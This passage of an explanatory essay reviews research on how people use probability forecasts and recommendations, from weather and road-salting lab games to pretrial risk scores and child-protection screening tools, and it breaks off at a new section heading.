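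Often the user can't check the forecast or pay for accuracy. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this situation in 1982. In their best-known example, an expert knows a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The user wants her action to equal the number, but the expert wants her action to be 0.1 higher. If she believed exact reports, the expert would add 0.1 to them. If she then subtracted 0.1, he would add more. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the number is above or below 0.3. If he wanted the action to be at least 0.25 higher, he couldn't credibly tell her anything. A safety officer who is slightly more cautious than his manager may therefore know the exact risk but be able to credibly report only "low" or "high".

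Weather forecasters have exaggerated the chance of rain because viewers blame them much more for a soaking than for an unexpectedly dry day. Nate Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it had rained only about 5% of the time. Inflating the forecast means deciding for viewers how bad a soaking is, and it misleads anyone who would change plans at a probability between the real chance and the stated one. Viewers can correct for a steady exaggeration that they know about, but a forecaster who notices them discounting his forecasts has a reason to exaggerate more.

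## Laboratory experiments: what people do with probabilities and recommendations

A weather forecaster who exaggerates the chance of rain assumes that viewers would handle the real figure badly. Experimenters can test that assumption in a laboratory, where they know the true probability, set the costs, and can give different people different versions of the same forecast.

### A game of costs and losses

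*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) turned the shopkeeper's problem into a game. In each round, a player either paid a fixed price for protection or risked losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss changed every round and averaged 50%. For 120 players, protection cost 25 tokens, so they should have paid whenever the chance of a loss was above 25%. For another 120, it cost 75 tokens, so the threshold was 75%.

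Each half had four treatments, with 30 players in each. One group knew only that the probability of loss averaged 50%, a second saw the probability for each round, a third received a recommendation to pay or to take the risk, and a fourth saw both the probability and the recommendation. Everyone played 100 rounds and learned after each one whether the loss had occurred. The recommendations matched the cost-loss rule exactly, and the instructions explained that following them would earn the most money on average.

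Players who know only the average should do the same thing in every round, which is to pay if protection costs 25 and run the risk if it costs 75. This is the usual action, and a forecast is useful when it gives them reason to do the opposite. The table gives the share of rounds in which players chose the better action.

| Cost of protection | Better action | No forecast | Probability | Recommendation | Both |
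|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Run the risk (usual) | 77% | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| 75 | Pay (unusual) | 22% | 88% | 62% | 82% |
| 25 | Pay (usual) | 70% | 78% | 87% | 83% |
| 25 | Run the risk (unusual) | 28% | 94% | 68% | 91% |

Recommendations worked slightly better than probabilities when the usual action was right, but probabilities worked better by about 25 percentage points when the unusual action was right. Players who saw both did nearly as well as the better group in every row.

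Recommendations have an advantage for the usual action because they leave the player nothing to work out. Bolton and Katok attribute the disadvantage for the unusual action to the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less willing to respond to the next warning. They found that the more often a player had seen the forecast's implied action turn out badly in earlier rounds, the less likely she was to take the unusual action when the forecast called for it. Her willingness to take the usual action didn't change, presumably because players who lose faith in a forecast fall back on what they would have done without one.

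Players showed a cry-wolf effect when they saw probabilities, but the effect was more than 50% larger when they saw only a recommendation. The recommendation "take the cost" doesn't warn players that some rounds will pass without a loss, while a forecast of "80%" leads them to expect this in one round in five.

Players who received recommendations also seem to have distrusted the more reliable ones. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a recommendation to take the usual action turned out badly 37.5% of the time, and a recommendation to take the unusual action only 12.5% of the time. Most bad outcomes therefore came from following recommendations to take the usual action, but players reacted by ignoring recommendations to take the unusual one.

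Players with recommendations ran the risk more often than players with probabilities when that was the usual action, and less often when it was the unusual one. Caution does not seem to explain this pattern. The recommendations assumed that players cared only about their average earnings, so cautious players should have resisted every recommendation to run a risk.

On the same assumption of evenly spread probabilities, players chose correctly in 82 to 83% of all rounds when shown probabilities, 80 to 83% when shown recommendations and 83 to 85% when shown both. Neither probabilities nor recommendations were clearly better overall. But conditions in the game were ideal for recommendations, because everyone in a group had the same costs and the adviser knew them, which is rarely true of all the people on a street.

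In a follow-up with 118 players, all with a cost of 75, Bolton and Katok explained to some of them how the adviser compared the cost with the average loss. The explanation did not significantly change how often players chose the better action. It weakened the cry-wolf effect a little, but providing the probability weakened it more, and providing both brought no further benefit. Many organisations publish the method behind their advice but not the probability, and this experiment suggests that the probability is more useful.

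### Salting the roads

Weather researchers have run similar experiments with a more realistic story. Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006), in *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, had 51 students at Penn State manage a company that kept a city's roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost 1,000 tokens a night. If the company didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, it paid a penalty ranging from 2,000 tokens on a Saturday to 10,000 on a Wednesday. Salting therefore had the lower expected cost when the chance of freezing was above 50% on a Saturday or above 10% on a Wednesday.

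One group saw only a temperature forecast and knew that the typical error was about 2°F. A second group also saw the likely error for each night, and a third saw all of this plus the probability of freezing. The researchers judged each decision by its average result given the true probability, so that luck didn't count. On that measure, the students earned 14,180 tokens a game with the forecast alone, 15,590 with the nightly error and 15,840 with the probability as well. The small difference in earnings between the last two groups could easily have been chance. Both of these groups also took about 30% less risk than the first, measured by the variance of their profits.

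Actual profits were almost identical, at 14,530, 14,530 and 14,690 tokens. Even after 90 nights, chance variation obscured the benefit of the better forecasts, so a manager who compared only profits would have seen no reason to pay for them. The information also made no difference to the best decision on most nights. Salting whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing matched the best strategy on all but 6 of the 30 nights in the first game, and on all but 2 and 3 nights in the other two.

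LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, used a version of the game to compare probabilities with recommendations. Students at the University of Washington managed the roads for 120 virtual days. Salting cost $1,000 and the penalty was always $6,000, so they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Some students saw only a temperature. Others also saw a probability, a frequency such as "20 out of 100 days like this", or a recommendation from a computer system that applied the 17% threshold. For half of the game, LeClerc doubled the typical error of the forecasts.

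The table covers the 150 students who received the more accurate forecasts first. The shortfall is how much worse their decisions did per day, on average, than the best strategy, with luck again removed.

| Information added to the temperature | Shortfall per day | Salted needlessly at 10–16% | Failed to salt at 17–23% | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $330 | 30% | 51% | 2.1 |
| Recommendation | $293 | 22% | 51% | 2.2 |
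| Probability | $223 | 10% | 65% | 2.6 |
| Frequency | $205 | 21% | 54% | 2.8 |

In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), students given a probability or a frequency did clearly better than those given only a temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. The recommendations brought no significant improvement, even though following them every day would have prevented any shortfall. When the forecasts became less accurate, everyone did worse, but students given a probability or frequency lost less.

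The order of the forecasts also mattered. Among students who received the poor forecasts first, the format made no significant difference, and they continued to make worse decisions and report less trust after the forecasts improved. A forecaster with a bad early record may therefore not regain users' trust by giving honest probabilities.

The fourth column of the table is the most worrying for serious risks. Students who saw a probability between 17% and 23% should have salted, but 65% of the time they didn't. They seem to have thought one chance in five was too small to act on. Those who described a threshold for salting put it at about 31% on average, nearly twice the correct figure. Of the 155 students who received a probability or frequency, only two mentioned comparing the cost of salting with the penalty.

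The theory of advisory forecasts assumes that users make this comparison. Here they made it badly enough to lose money at a threshold of 17%, even though they could see the costs and had 120 days to practise. The right threshold for an action that could start a pandemic is far below 1%. These experiments give no grounds for assuming that a laboratory director who reads "0.5%" will recognise it as a reason to stop.

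LeClerc tried two remedies in a second experiment with 169 students. Some students read the arithmetic behind the recommendations. Others read that the advice would give good results in the long run even if it looked wrong on particular days, just as a fair coin may not land heads exactly five times in ten. Neither explanation raised trust or improved the students' average results, which agrees with Bolton and Katok's follow-up. In this experiment, however, students with recommendations made fewer mistakes close to the threshold than students without them.

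A third experiment, with 178 students, combined the recommendation with a probability or a frequency. Both groups did much better than students who had only a temperature. LeClerc concluded that the combination was the best format, but the experiment had no group with a probability alone, so it can't show what the recommendation added. An earlier conference summary, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, reported that recommendations added nothing once people had the uncertainty estimates. In 60% of cases where the chance of freezing was 17 to 23%, students who saw both a recommendation and a probability still failed to salt.

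### False alarms

Surprisingly, the students in Washington ignored good advice, while Bolton and Katok's players followed theirs most of the time. False alarms are probably part of the reason. In the more accurate half of LeClerc's game, the computer recommended salting on 42 of 60 days, but the temperature fell below freezing on only 17 of those 42. Almost 60% of its recommendations were therefore false alarms, even though the advice was right given the costs. On average, students followed the advice for three days before they gave up on it.

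This problem is hard to avoid when a disaster costs much more than protection. If the threshold is 1%, then even in a perfectly run system, 99 out of 100 warnings issued at exactly that probability will be false alarms. One proposal is to warn only at higher probabilities, in the hope that users will take the remaining warnings more seriously. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, using a version of the road game in which the best threshold was 20%. They compared systems that recommended salting at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, with and without showing users the probability. Slightly reducing false alarms had no significant effect on compliance or the quality of decisions, and very high or very low false alarm rates led to worse decisions. Showing the probability improved both compliance and decisions.

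People who issue warnings can also benefit from seeing a probability. In *The Effect of Probabilistic Information on Threshold Forecasts*, Joslyn, Pak and colleagues asked ten students with training in forecasting to decide when to warn small boats of winds above 20 knots. For half of the forecasts, the students had a chart showing the probability of such winds. When that probability was below 10%, they issued warnings 12% of the time with the chart and 23% without it. When it was above 90%, they issued warnings 88% of the time with the chart and 81% without it.

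Overall, false alarms fell from 28% of cases to 15%, but the student forecasters also warned of slightly fewer of the periods that did turn out windy, 66% instead of 71%. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how bad it is to miss a gale, which the students had to decide for themselves. In trial runs, several forecasters had ignored the chart because they didn't think it was useful, so the researchers required everyone in the main experiment to write down the chart's probabilities. An ordinary weather office may not require this.

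### When the forecast is about a person

In the road game, the experimenter decided in advance how bad ice was, but a judge has to decide for herself how bad it is to jail someone who would have done no harm. Separating forecasts from decisions works in such cases only if a forecast changes the judge's estimate of the risk without changing how much that risk matters to her.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to decide whether to release defendants before trial or whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Some participants saw a computer's estimate of the risk, which made their own predictions more accurate but also changed how they used those predictions. In the court cases, they became more sensitive to differences in perceived risk, which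 increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, they became more averse to risk in general, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%.

Suppose that without a score, people detain 20% of the defendants they think have a 20% chance of reoffending, and 50% of those they put at 50%. If the score only informed them, it would change their estimates of defendants' risk but not the detention rate at each estimate. Green and Chen's result for the court cases is more like people with a score detaining 15% of the defendants they put at 20%, and 60% of those they put at 50%. Nobody has argued for this change in policy, and the people making it may not notice it.

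The experiment shows that giving people only a probability can still influence how much weight they give to risk, which is the part of the decision they were meant to keep. The new weighting may be better than the old one, since people may neglect risk when it is vague, and a number may help them apply the values they already hold. We can't tell from the experiment whether it is better, because nobody knows how much weight the participants should have given to risk.

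Recommendations can change preferences more directly. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess model a decision maker who sees a downside to departing from a computer's recommendation. For example, a judge might expect newspapers to blame her if she releases a defendant whom the computer labelled dangerous and he then commits a crime.

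Suppose that detaining a defendant does harm worth 40 and a new crime does harm worth 100. By the cost-loss rule, the judge should detain anyone whose risk is above 40%. If ignoring the label would bring her blame worth another 60 in the event of a crime, her threshold falls to 40/160, or 25%. She would then detain a defendant with a 30% risk whom she would have released without the label, even if the label told her nothing new about him. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest designing the computer to withhold some recommendations. This would make sense where a recommendation adds little information but a lot of pressure. But a bare probability of 70% could create some of the same pressure, since a journalist can quote that too.

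### Following bad advice

Bolton and Katok, like LeClerc, gave players advice that was always right on average, so players could err only by following it too little. The opposite mistake is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when ignoring it would have been better. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was reliable but not perfect, and they did worse than students without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong instructions even when other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted them.

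Other experiments have found no such bias. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) used a game in which players drilled for oil on a map. They could see which squares were forest, where drilling harmed the environment, but not where the oil was. An AI tool suggested squares to more than 400 players, who stayed close to its suggestions when it was accurate and practically ignored it when it wasn't.

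Some versions of the tool accounted only for the oil, and players knew they had to account for the cost themselves. This division of labour is similar to the one behind advisory forecasts, and it worked fairly well. When the cost was high, players scored 71 points per turn with this tool and 74 with one that included the cost, a difference that could have been due to chance. When the cost was low, they scored 74 and 75. But players could easily see the cost, and they received a result within seconds of every choice.

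In a survey afterwards, players who had ignored the least accurate tool still expressed moderate acceptance of it. Their median rating was within 5 points, on a 40-point scale, of the ratings for the better tools. This suggests that user satisfaction is weak evidence of a tool's quality, although companies that sell forecasts often quote satisfied customers.

Solans and colleagues note that earlier studies of reliance conflict. In some experiments, people relied on machines more when the machines were right. In others, they followed wrong advice on tasks they could do well themselves, even after being warned that the machine's confidence was low. People seem to judge a tool better when its errors follow a simple pattern and feedback comes quickly, but neither is true of forecasts of rare disasters.

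Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to beat both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The oil game fits this pattern, since unaided players beat even the most accurate tool, and players with a tool did better still.

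This means that users may make an advisory forecast worse by adjusting it. If a tool estimates a 5% risk of an accident and forecasts such risks better than the company's managers do, the managers will usually add error by changing the estimate to 2%. But most of these experiments used accuracy as the standard, so the finding does not show that the tool should decide whether to go ahead.

Language models have since made it easy to study forecasts that people can question. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had 991 people answer six forecasting questions. Some could consult an assistant told to reason like a superforecaster, and others could consult one designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Both assistants made people 24 to 28% more accurate than the control group. Excluding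 one unusual question, the improvement was 41% for the superforecasting assistant and 29% for the overconfident one.

The similar results for the two assistants may mean that people can extract something useful from flawed advice. That would be reassuring, but the results may also mean that people might not notice if they were using the worse assistant. The participants only had to forecast events, not make decisions based on their forecasts, such as whether to cancel a project.

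### When the user would rather not know

The economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang gave people a reason to avoid a forecast in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). Each participant chose between option A, which paid them $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid them $5 each. When participants could see all the amounts, 74% gave up a dollar and chose B.

In another version, participants still saw that A paid them $6 and B paid them $5, but the stranger's payments were hidden. Those payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both people. Participants could click a button to find out for free, but about 44% didn't. When the payments were the same as in the first version, fewer than half of the participants chose B.

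The button gave participants a free and perfectly accurate forecast of the harm their own choice would do to someone else. A participant who chose A without clicking had a 50% chance of costing the stranger $4 to gain $1. Few people would openly make that choice, but many will make it if they can say they didn't know. A company that never orders a forecast of the risk to its neighbours is in much the same position as a participant who doesn't click.

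Later experiments have confirmed that this is common. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues combined 22 studies with 6,531 participants and found that about 40% of people avoided easily available information on how their choice would affect others. When people could avoid the information, altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when they received it automatically. People who chose to find out were about 7 points more likely to be generous than those who received the information automatically, so the people who seek it out are partly those who already care about others. This suggests that voluntary forecasts of harm to others will mostly help companies that are already inclined to avoid that harm.

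Besides avoiding a forecast, users can be selective by believing it more readily when it matches what they already think. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) looked for this in three Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In the first, 605 people received a prediction that other evidence contradicted. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias.

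The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied whether the prediction matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. People followed the prediction more often when it matched the stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. This selective adherence didn't appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the reason may be a recent scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to look for benefit fraud. That would mean people can learn to resist the bias, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and the civil servants may have differed from the public in other ways.

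Even the positive result is only indirectly relevant to a company that wants to launch a product. The participants may have been prejudiced, but they had no financial stake in the decision. Dana and his colleagues gave people a financial motive, but the information was certain and participants chose whether to see it. None of these experiments let someone who wanted to go ahead order a second forecast after a discouraging first one, or change the question. The theory suggests that these are the most damaging things such a person can do.

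Most of the stakes were also tiny. In Bolton and Katok's game, losing 100 tokens cost a player 10 cents, and the average player took home $17. Payments this small are enough to hold people's attention. As Roulston and colleagues explain, they also give everyone known preferences, so researchers can see how well people act on them. The method therefore leaves out the hardest part of many real decisions, which is working out how bad the possible outcomes are. It also can't show what people do with a forecast of a disaster they have never experienced and will probably never see.

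Using students is probably less of a problem for the basic findings about format. Bolton and Katok obtained similar results from mostly American-based undergraduates at one university and mainly foreign graduate students at another, although both groups studied business or engineering. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reports that the benefits of numerical forecasts do not depend on higher education. But a student who can use a probability of ice has never had to tell investors that a launch is off. Experience might make a launch director better at judging a 5% risk, but she also has far more to gain from disbelieving it than participants in Dana's experiment, where the reward for choosing option A was one dollar.

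## What happened when courts, child-protection agencies and governments received forecasts

Judges and child-protection workers use forecasts in cases where a mistake can put someone in jail for months or leave a child with a violent parent. Their decisions show how forecasts fare over years of ordinary work. They can't show what a launch director would do with bad news, because these officials receive forecasts about other people's behaviour and earn nothing by choosing one way or the other. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that more than 60% of Americans live in places where courts use risk assessment tools.

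### How a risk score reaches a judge

Shortly after an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return to court or to require cash bail. Many defendants who can't pay bail stay in jail until trial. Dozens of jurisdictions give the judge a tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

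The tool uses the defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history. A formula turns these into a yes-or-no flag for violent crime and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new crime. A local guideline then converts the scores into a recommendation about release, bail and monitoring. The judge receives the inputs, scores and recommendation together and can follow or override the recommendation.

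The researchers who built the formula are meant to supply the facts, the local authorities to supply the values through the guideline, and the judge to make the decision. But a score of 4 is not a probability, so a judge can't compare it with an action threshold unless someone tells her what share of defendants with that score go on to offend. Without that figure, only the printout's recommendation connects the score to a decision.

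### What a better forecast could achieve

The best-known argument for giving judges forecasts comes from a simulation by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, they trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand New York City cases to predict which defendants would miss court if released. State law required judges to consider only that risk.

The records couldn't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. Kleinberg and his colleagues got around this by comparing judges, since courts assign cases more or less at random and some judges release more people than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and had the algorithm pick the riskiest to jail until the share jailed matched a stricter judge's. They then compared how often the remaining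 defendants missed court with how often those released by the stricter judge did.

The algorithm could have cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by about 42% without more missed dates. The judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56% of those released then failed to appear. A second model, which only imitated the judges' decisions, also did better than the judges, which suggests that they were treating irrelevant details as informative.

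The simulation, in which no judge saw a forecast, measures what a court could gain if somebody always acted on the algorithm's predictions, and real courts have gained much less.

### What judges did with their scores

In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score and made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million cases. Judges changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. Over the next few years, judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes rose slightly, although supporters had hoped the scores would allow more releases without more crime.

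Alex Albright examined the same law in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). Judges were more likely to override the default of release for a Black defendant with a moderate score than for a similar white defendant with the same score. The law allowed these overrides, and the gap between the two groups widened.

Virginia uses risk scores at sentencing, partly to find people convicted of non-violent offences who could safely avoid prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to high-scoring defendants and shorter sentences to low-scoring ones. But there was no robust evidence that people reoffended less. One reason was that judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, who have some of the highest scores. Judges also appeared to use the scores less as time passed.

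Studies of a new law can confuse its effects with those of other changes at the time. Two trials avoided this problem by randomly choosing which cases came with the PSA. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 cases in Utah, where judges worked only from paper files, without seeing the defendant. The table, calculated from the two trials' counts, shows the share of cases in which the judge departed from the guideline's recommendation.

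| Place and recommendation | Judge chose otherwise without seeing it | Judge chose otherwise after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, release | 15% | 11% |
| Dane County, cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Utah, release | 80% | 72% |
| Utah, something stricter | 15% | 16% |

Seeing the recommendation made judges more likely to follow it in three of the four rows, but by less than 10 percentage points. The Wisconsin judge was often more lenient than the guideline, rejecting about half of its recommendations for cash bail, while Utah judges were often stricter, demanding bail in almost three-quarters of the cases where the guideline recommended release. Each place wrote its own guideline, so the guidelines may explain this difference as much as the judges do.

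In Dane County, the judge made about as many mistakes with the PSA scores as without them, where a mistake means releasing someone who then misbehaved or requiring cash bail from someone who wouldn't have. Following every PSA recommendation would have been worse, mainly because it would have put more people on cash bail who wouldn't have misbehaved.

For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's own decisions were preferable to the tool's recommendations for anyone who considers a needless demand for bail at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. By the cost-loss rule, these are people whose threshold for demanding bail is at least a 26% chance of violent crime (0.35/1.35). The evidence was ambiguous for people with much lower thresholds, and it came from only about 40% of the cases in the trial.

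When Ben-Michael and colleagues replaced the PSA with Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, the model was also harsher than the judge. It had only the PSA's inputs, and newer models might do better. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had likewise found little overall effect on the judge. It did find hints that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, which would widen an existing gap.

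*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that when bail judges overrode an algorithm, 90% of them made less accurate decisions than it would have, and most did no better than if they had picked cases to override at random. This is nearly the opposite of what the Wisconsin results might suggest, that courts should trust judges over algorithms. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic recent events.

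So a court can't tell whether overrides help without checking its own judges and tool. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Bad forecasts, bad use and different aims

A score may fail to improve results because the forecast is poor or because the guideline that turns it into a recommendation is. A court can partly check the forecast by comparing scores with what released defendants did, but it can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. In Dane County, the scores might have been reasonably accurate and the guideline too strict. The 2020 analysis concluded that the recommendations might be needlessly severe unless the county gave heavy weight to preventing missed court dates and new crimes. If the guideline was the problem, the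 county should change it and keep the formula that produces the scores.

A judge may also use a good forecast badly, for example by overriding it at random or by being stricter with Black defendants than with other defendants who have the same score and a similar history. But comparing the defendants a judge releases with those she doesn't can be misleading. In the half of the Utah trial without scores, among defendants for whom the guideline recommended release, 14.0% of those given cash bail were arrested or cited for a new offence within two years, compared with 9.8% of those the judge released. The judges may have spotted the riskier people, but the bail itself may also have changed what defendants did next, since a few weeks in jail can make someone lose a job.

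The Virginia judges probably understood the risk and used the forecasts reasonably when they were lenient towards young people. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old. A judge can believe a forecast that a young man is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence would be unjust. Her decision looks like a failure if success is measured only by how many people reoffend.

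This is a good argument for separating the forecast from the decision when the forecast is about someone other than the person deciding. A judge must consider guilt as well as risk when sentencing, and a probability of reoffending contains no information about guilt. But the same freedom to override the forecast protected the judges in Kentucky who treated Black defendants more strictly. Requiring a written reason for each override would make it easier to tell justified overrides from unjustified ones, though people can find a respectable reason for almost any decision.

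### A hotline in Pittsburgh

Child-protection workers have somewhat better results with forecasts. Since 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone reports a child at risk, the worker takes down the details and looks up the family's history. The tool then searches county records and shows a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years. The worker and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator, who doesn't see the score. For the highest scores, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception.

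For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw wrong scores without being told. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Workers changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could see the allegation and the family's file, and presumably noticed when the score didn't match.

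A study of four years of decisions found that the workers also narrowed the racial gap in investigations. If the county had followed the tool alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers' choices were safer for the children, because it could come from investigating too few Black families or too many white ones.

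The strongest evidence comes from a field experiment by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, who looked at what happened to the children. Teams of social workers in another county discussed each report and decided whether to investigate, and a lottery determined whether they saw an algorithm's score. When teams saw the score, hospital treatment for child injuries fell by about 30%, and racial disparities narrowed. Their notes suggest that having the score let them concentrate on other details of the allegation, and they did not simply obey it.

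This is close to how an advisory forecast should work. The forecaster summarised the records, and the workers added what the records didn't contain. The results may differ from those for bail because the officials have different information. A hotline worker hears a new story on every call, while a bail judge in Utah has little more than the charges, a criminal record and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer. But one experiment in one county is limited evidence for an effect as large as 30%, and serious injuries are rare enough that chance could have affected the result.

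### What the scores actually predict

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but their records show only whether the police caught someone. In the PSA trials, a "new criminal activity" is an arrest or citation for an offence that can lead to jail. Suppose 40% of defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence. If the police catch half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other, the arrest rates are 20% and 10%. Perfectly calibrated forecasts of arrest would reflect that difference, so a judge who jailed defendants with a forecast above 15% would jail people in the first neighbourhood and release people in the second who were just as likely to reoffend.

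The judge can't correct this by choosing a different threshold, because the problem is in what the forecaster predicted. She would need to know how thoroughly the police patrol each area. The Allegheny tool has a related problem because it forecasts what the county itself will do. If caseworkers were too quick to remove children from poor families in the past, the tool will give poor families high scores, and more of them will face an investigation that could end in removal.

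### Who is at risk and who would benefit

Even with a perfect forecast of crime, a judge wouldn't know what her decision would change. Suppose three defendants would miss court with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 45% if released on a promise to return, and the county has one place in a supervision programme. Supervision would lower the first defendant's risk to 10%, because he mainly needs reminders. It wouldn't change the second's risk and would lower the third's only to 40%. The place would do the most good for the first defendant, but a judge who went by risk scores would give it to the third.

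Imai and colleagues therefore propose a "triage score" based on what would happen under each available decision. It separates people who would stay out of trouble with or without bail, people whom bail would keep out of trouble, people who would offend either way, and people whom bail would push into crime. A user can then weight each combination of decision and outcome separately. This is the same kind of option-by-option forecast that FutureSearch sells, and it is just as hard to check. Imai and colleagues had to assume that they had seen everything the Utah judges saw, which was plausible because the judges had only a file.

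In real programmes, a person's risk often doesn't predict how much an intervention will help them. Cook County, Illinois, for a time used PSA scores to recommend supervised release for high-risk defendants. In estimates reported by Liu and colleagues, supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more for riskier people, but the effect also varied a great deal by race. An American programme scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 on how long they were likely to need benefits, and required those with high scores to attend training and other services. The forecasts were better than earlier ones in other states, but they were generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

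Officials may not use estimates of benefits even when they have them. In one large pilot, randomly chosen caseworkers received software that suggested the employment programme likely to help each client most, and they mostly ignored it. There can also be moral reasons to help the people in the worst position even if others would gain more. Liu and colleagues ask only that officials defend such a choice on moral grounds, not claim that it makes the programme more efficient.

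Sometimes a forecast of risk is enough, as it was for the shopkeeper by the river, because she knew that moving her stock would save it. Liu and colleagues think a large cash grant to people about to lose their homes may be similar. If the grant prevents homelessness for nearly everyone who gets it, the agency needs to know only who is about to become homeless. Jail before trial prevents most crime while it lasts, so risk matters there too, but the judge still has to weigh what jail does to the defendant.

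### The case against predicting people

Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to basing AI policy on extinction forecasts, object more broadly to forecasts about individuals. With Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas, they wrote *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), about systems that use machine learning to predict someone's future and then make a decision about that person. They argue that the same faults recur across very different uses, and that developers should have to show a system avoids them before anyone adopts it.

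Two of these faults are the gap between risk and benefit and the use of stand-ins such as arrest. Another is that models learn from old data, and conditions change. If a county starts helping defendants get to court, a model trained on earlier cases will overestimate how many will miss it. People's lives are also hard to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, many teams used detailed surveys of families to forecast outcomes such as eviction and school grades. The most complex models did little better than simple ones that used a few facts.

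Wang and her colleagues also say that errors often affect some groups more than others, that people may change their behaviour to improve their scores, and that a fair appeals system would take much of the time and money that automation is supposed to save. They think these faults together undermine the claim that such systems are legitimate because they are accurate.

But judges and caseworkers predict too. Without the algorithm, an official has to guess at the same future from the same incomplete records, and in New York the guesses were considerably worse than the algorithm's. Liu and colleagues, who include all four critics, argue that without a model, an agency that can't help everyone falls back on a waiting list, priority categories or a caseworker's instinct, any of which may be less fair. The experiment by Grimon and Mills also provides direct evidence, from one agency, against the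 claim that good predictions don't lead to good decisions.

Leaving the choice to an official deals with some of the objections, because she can hear an appeal, correct an error in the file and notice that a defendant's circumstances have changed. But she can't fix a tool that forecasts the wrong outcome, because the error affects every case in the same way and she sees them one at a time. Someone has to fix it before the scores reach her, and the people who bear the consequences ought to have some say in it. The critics are right to put the burden of proof on the developer, since a defendant can't seek a score elsewhere or refuse to have one.

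### Mistakes that nobody sees

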